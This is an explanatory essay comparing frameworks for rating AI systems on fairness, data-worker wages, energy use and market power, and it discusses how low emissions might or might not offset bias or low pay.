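### Fairness, wages, energy and market power

One fairness indicator is the use of methods for measuring fairness and bias. *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (Corrêa and Mönig, 2024) uses the example of a credit-scoring system that gives good scores to 85% of an ethnic majority and 50% of a minority. Under a common rule of thumb, a gap is suspicious if the minority's rate is below 80% of the majority's. Here it is 50 ÷ 85, or 59%. The gap alone doesn't show the cause, since the groups may differ in income. Corrêa and Mönig therefore describe a second test, in which the tester changes one attribute,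 such as ethnicity, and checks whether the output changes.

A bank that ran either test would satisfy this indicator whatever the result. Another indicator covers measures to eliminate discrimination but sets no limit on how much may remain.

On labour, the framework includes "fair wages along the AI-lifecycle", which covers the people who label a company's data as well as its own staff. Rohde and colleagues don't define a fair wage. In *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya, most of whom label data for AI. The most common pay was $200 to $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540. About half worked 40 to 60 hours a week. At 50 hours a week, $250 a month is about $1.15 an hour.

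That pay looks low, but whether it is unfair depends on what it is compared with, such as the legal minimum, the local cost of living, or what the same client pays elsewhere. The survey may also overstate the problem, because Wilson and colleagues found their respondents through a data workers' collective, and people with complaints are more likely to join one. A company that buys a finished model usually can't even find out who labelled the data.

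The energy criterion has seven indicators. One is whether developers measure the model's efficiency, and the others include choosing simpler models, starting from pre-trained ones and compressing them. The developer of the invented model A could do all seven, and the model could still use 10 Wh per task, compared with 0.5 Wh for model C, whose developer did none of them. Such indicators are still useful to small organisations, which can answer them without a power meter and use each "no" to identify something they could change.

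Market concentration comes under the criterion of market diversity. One of its indicators is "multihoming and compatibility", where multihoming means using several competing platforms at once. A hospital that can send its scans to any of three suppliers' models can drop one that raises its prices. The other indicators concern access to code, data, tools and programming interfaces. All five describe how open one company's product is, not how much of the market that company controls. Concentration can also be outside any single developer's control. Wilson and colleagues report a projection that the United States will receive more than half of the world's data-centre investment over the next five years.

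Rohde and colleagues recognise this limit. They sorted the indicators by who could act on them: an organisation, the developers of a particular system, or a government. They left the indicators for governments out of their questionnaire.

### The questionnaire and its colours

AlgorithmWatch's *How Sustainable Is My AI?* (2023) introduces the questionnaire, an online tool for organisations that develop or buy AI. It has up to 66 questions. Each answer earns points, which the software adds up in ten groups, and traffic-light colours help the organisation judge its answers. The organisation can then download a PDF listing its strong and weak areas and recommended improvements. At release, the tool was available only in German.

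Rohde and colleagues illustrate the advice with an invented organisation. It has a code of ethics, which is a good first step, and they advise it to set up an internal body that monitors compliance and can object to a project. It uses certified data centres but could improve by arranging for a recycling company to take its old machines.

Before releasing the tool, the team tried an earlier version with four organisations that develop AI. They interviewed each one, let it fill in the questionnaire, interviewed it again and revised the questions. They had agreed not to publish the results, which is why their example is invented. Outsiders therefore can't see how a real organisation scored or whether it changed anything afterwards.

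Reporting by group prevents a good energy result from hiding a bad fairness result, but a good result on one indicator can still offset a bad one in the same group. If each of the four fairness indicators were worth one point, a bank that assessed the potential for discrimination, listed the vulnerable groups and measured the bias would score three out of four without correcting the bias.

### Self-assessment and outside audits

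An organisation has little reason to cheat on such a questionnaire if it wants only the recommendations, but it does if it plans to show the result to customers, and nobody checks its answers. Taking part is also voluntary. Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating ESG and AI*, report that 34% of the companies they invited to interviews about responsible AI declined, some because they had made little progress with AI. Of those that took part, 40% had an internal policy on responsible AI but only 10% had published one. Voluntary assessments probably attract the companies that have done the most on responsible AI.

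Züger, State and Winter (2026), in *Impact Matters!*, criticise the SustAIn indicators for allowing relatively simple yes-or-no answers, although they used the framework as a starting point for their own method, Impact-AI. They published the method in January 2026, with Greenpeace among their partners. Outside auditors read the documents of a project that is already running and consult independent experts in its field. They then hold at least four interviews, two with an organisational lead and two with a technical lead, covering 218 questions in all. If necessary, they also interview users or people affected by the system.

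The auditors analyse the transcripts and rate the project on 32 criteria, using a five-step scale from green to red. Many of the questions are open, so a project leader has to explain who influenced which design decision instead of ticking a box for stakeholder participation. The method also covers the public interest, for example why the project needs AI at all and whether third parties can check its claims.

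When they submitted the paper, Züger and colleagues had completed two audits and planned to apply the method to 15 projects. Two audits are too few to show whether different teams of auditors would give the same project the same colours, and the researchers still want to write worst-case and best-case descriptions to make the ratings more consistent. The method also needs the project's consent, and most of the evidence comes from people who built or run the system. Auditors can't learn from an interview that a model discriminates if its developers have never checked. The researchers plan to add experiments on models and data where they get access.

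### A weighted index, an investor's rating and a limit

Thelisson, Mika and colleagues (2023) combine the different qualities into one number, the ESG Digital and Green Index, in *Toward Responsible AI Use*. ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, the headings under which many investors judge companies. A company answers a survey, and the software calculates a weighted average. The environment gets 50% of the weight, social matters 20%, governance 15%, and the company's general sustainability strategy 15%.

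Climate change gets half of the environmental weight, or 25% of the index, while biodiversity gets 2.5%. Privacy shares 6.7% with data security, staff safety guidelines and risk assessment. The list of indicators doesn't specifically cover biased decisions or the pay of outside data workers, so a bank with a discriminatory loan model could still get a high score. Thelisson and colleagues admit that the weights may seem arbitrary and say that they need studies to justify them.

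The averaging also conflicts with Thelisson and colleagues' own theory, which builds on the economist Kate Raworth's "doughnut" model. In that model, people's basic needs form a floor and the planet's limits form a ceiling. They call this strong sustainability and contrast it with weak sustainability, which lets one kind of capital replace another. A weighted average allows that replacement. A company that scores 100 on everything except social matters, where it scores 0, still gets 80 overall. A geometric mean, which is a kind of weighted product, would give it 0. Thelisson and colleagues mention this option but choose the average.

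Lee and colleagues, from Australia's national science agency and the fund manager Alphinity, designed their framework for investors. They first interviewed 28 companies. Investors using the framework identify risky uses of AI in an industry, check ten indicators of how the company governs AI, and then ask up to 42 detailed questions under eight ethical principles. Each answer gets 0 to 5 points, and the average for a principle suggests its rating:

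| Average | Rating |
|---|---|
| 4.5 or more | Strong |
| 3 to below 4.5 | Moderate |
| 1.5 to below 3 | Weak |
| Below 1.5 | Unacceptable |

A principle can be rated Moderate even if the company offered no evidence on one of the principle's four questions, because scores of 5, 5, 5 and 0 average 3.75. Fairness and environmental wellbeing are rated separately, so carbon savings don't raise a fairness rating. Investors may also overrule the calculated rating.

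The points mostly reward disclosure. A company gets 0 if it provides no evidence and 5 if it discloses everything investors need. If the scale is applied literally, a company that thoroughly documented its biased hiring software could outscore a company with fair software that published nothing. Lee and colleagues want to encourage disclosure, and an investor who reads the evidence would notice the bias, but someone who sees only the word "Strong" would not.

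Corrêa and Mönig, at the University of Bonn, rate a system's risk separately for fairness, privacy, safety, sustainability, transparency and truthfulness, using the four classes of the EU's AI Act (minimal, limited, high and unacceptable). The only step they require for a system with an unacceptable risk is shutting it down. For sustainability, the risk is unacceptable if emissions exceed 50 tonnes of CO2e in a single month of training or use, a limit that does not appear in the Act.

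The limit of 50 tonnes a month applies to total emissions, so it restricts popular services most. At 400 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, model A could handle 12.5 million tasks a month, B 62.5 million and C 250 million. Jegham and colleagues estimate that a short GPT-4o answer emits 0.15 grams and that GPT-4o receives 700 million queries a day. At that rate, it would have reached the monthly limit in about half a day. Wilson and colleagues cite Meta's figure of 8,930 tonnes for training the largest Llama 3.1 model. Meta would have had to spread that training over about 15 years to stay within the limit.

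A developer could also avoid the limit by training more slowly, because it applies to monthly rather than total emissions. Training that emits 120 tonnes over three months would pass, while training that emits 60 tonnes in one month would not. The figure seems to come from the footprint of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, rather than from an estimate of how much carbon is too much, so a strict limit can be as arbitrary as a weight.

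### Can low emissions make up for bias or low pay?

Suppose a lender has very low emissions and a loan model that discriminates. The designs would treat it differently:

| Design | Likely result |
|---|---|
| SustAIn questionnaire | Poor on fairness and good on energy, if the lender answers honestly |
| ESG Digital and Green Index | A high total |
| Investors' framework | Separate ratings for fairness and environmental wellbeing, which depend on disclosure |
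| Catalogue of requirements | The lender must analyse and reduce the bias, whatever its emissions |
| Impact-AI audit | Separate colours, chosen by outsiders |

Thelisson and colleagues favour averaging because a single index lets a company track its progress and makes the importance of each category explicit. They hope it will lead to a label for AI like the Nutri-Score on food. There is also a moral argument for averaging. Emissions harm people too, through heat, floods and failed harvests, so refusing to weigh them against discrimination ignores some victims to protect others.

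But the percentage weights in an index don't reflect how serious those injuries are. Suppose the lender makes 100,000 decisions a year and replaces model A with model B, which uses 8 Wh less per decision and so saves 320 kilograms of CO2e a year. B is ten percentage points less accurate, so it gets 10,000 more decisions wrong, and most of those errors might fall on one minority. The saving is 32 grams per extra error, which is worth less than a cent at $200 per tonne, a fairly high estimate of the damage from carbon. Someone who added up the harm to everyone would reject the switch, but an index that gave the environment half the weight could rank B above A.

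Corrêa and Mönig support minimum standards. They accept that developers must sometimes prioritize one principle over another and that no fixed ranking determines which. But they think some compromises may be "ethically untenable", mainly where fundamental rights are at stake. Züger and colleagues similarly describe the law as a set of negotiated minimum standards that every AI project must meet. AlgorithmWatch's three conditions also suggest minimum standards, although its questionnaire awards points.

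The case for minimums is strongest when the person harmed gets nothing in return. The bank's lower electricity use doesn't compensate a rejected applicant or an underpaid data worker, and a fair decision for one applicant doesn't repair an unfair one for another. Carbon is different because a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a real cut in one place can make up for emissions in another. Corrêa and Mönig allow this kind of trade when they recommend that companies offset their emissions by paying for projects such as reforestation.

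One difficulty with minimums is that somebody has to choose them. The catalogue gives a number for carbon, where harm grows gradually, but for fairness it relies on a judgement about whether a system can violate human rights. For wages, a legal minimum or a published estimate of the cost of living would be easier to apply than the word "fair".

Rohde and colleagues would leave the trade-offs to public debate, because some have no solution and society has to decide which criteria come first. Züger and colleagues reach a similar position for a different reason. They doubt that anyone can calculate whether AI's environmental benefits outweigh its burdens worldwide, so they examine each project separately and publish the colours for people to discuss. They put the environment first, then society, then the economy, because people and businesses depend on a habitable planet. Applied to every decision,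 that order would let a small carbon saving outweigh serious discrimination, but they don't use it to calculate a score, and they treat sustainability and the public interest as equals.

Separate reporting leaves the buyer to decide how much each measure matters, so it does nothing for data workers if the buyer doesn't care about them. It works best when models must first meet minimum standards. A lender could exclude any model that fails a discrimination test or whose supplier can't show that its data workers earn a living wage, then compare the rest on accuracy, price and carbon.

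### Where the goals conflict and where they agree

The clearest measured conflict between SustAIn's goals involves compression, which removes parameters from a model or stores them less precisely to save energy. Sara Hooker and colleagues, then mostly at Google, showed in 2020 that image models can lose most of their parameters with little change in overall accuracy, while errors rise disproportionately for groups that are rare in the training pictures. SustAIn's energy criterion gives credit for compression, so a company that follows it could make its model less fair without noticing. The company can detect this by measuring errors for each group again after compression, which takes little computation compared with training.

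Privacy can also conflict with fairness. Differential privacy, which Corrêa and Mönig recommend, adds random noise during training to make it hard to tell whether a person's data was included. The noise tends to hide rare patterns first, and in 2019 Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that accuracy fell most for underrepresented groups. Differential privacy also takes more computing, because the training software has to limit each example's influence separately. Collecting more data about underrepresented groups would improve accuracy, but Corrêa and Mönig warn that it also means storing more sensitive information about vulnerable people.

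Measures that make AI safer for users can be hard on the workers who carry them out. Half of the Kenyan workers in the survey by Wilson and colleagues moderate content, which companies increasingly call "trust and safety" work. Of all 134 workers surveyed, 60 saw graphic material every day, and those who saw more of it weren't paid more. A scorecard that rewarded safety but had no labour indicator would count the filtered content as a success and leave out the burden on the people who had to look at it.

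Rohde and colleagues describe a conflict between protecting the environment and preserving competition. Large cloud providers often run their hardware more efficiently than a company can on its own premises, but moving work to them strengthens a few dominant firms. Nobody has put the two effects on a common scale, and it is unclear what unit that scale would use.

Some apparent conflicts between ethical goals and energy use are small. English makes up 57% of the text data on Hugging Face by volume, but only 18% of the world's people speak it, according to Wilson and colleagues. Correcting this would require storing more data, but storage on Hugging Face's own servers has used only about 1 gigawatt-hour in total. Wilson and colleagues estimate that copies on users' machines have used more than 2,000 times as much, based on a guess that people keep one download in ten for three months. The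 most popular 1% of datasets account for 87% of downloads, so adding data in neglected languages would probably increase storage energy very little, though the energy used to train on it would matter more.

Other goals are independent of each other. Wilson and colleagues calculate that storing the datasets in the European Union instead of the United States would cut the associated emissions by 38%, but this move would not change the pay of the people who labelled the data.

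Some choices serve more than one goal. Rohde and colleagues suggest that less complex models make human supervision easier, and such models also usually need less energy. Reusing an open model saves the energy of training another one, and Corrêa and Mönig add that it lets smaller organisations take part. But an open model can carry its original biases into every product that uses it, so each user has to test it again.

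Sasha Luccioni, who led the AI Energy Score, argued in a 2025 essay with three co-authors that researchers should study ethics and environmental effects together. They wrote that carbon studies tend to overlook how the pursuit of ever larger models shuts out researchers with less money, while audits for bias rarely consider the environment. Züger and colleagues found the same gap and knew of only one earlier practical method that covered both, from Rohde and colleagues. Studying the two together would reveal conflicts that separate studies are likely to miss, such as the one between compression and fairness. Researchers could do this without combining the results into one score.
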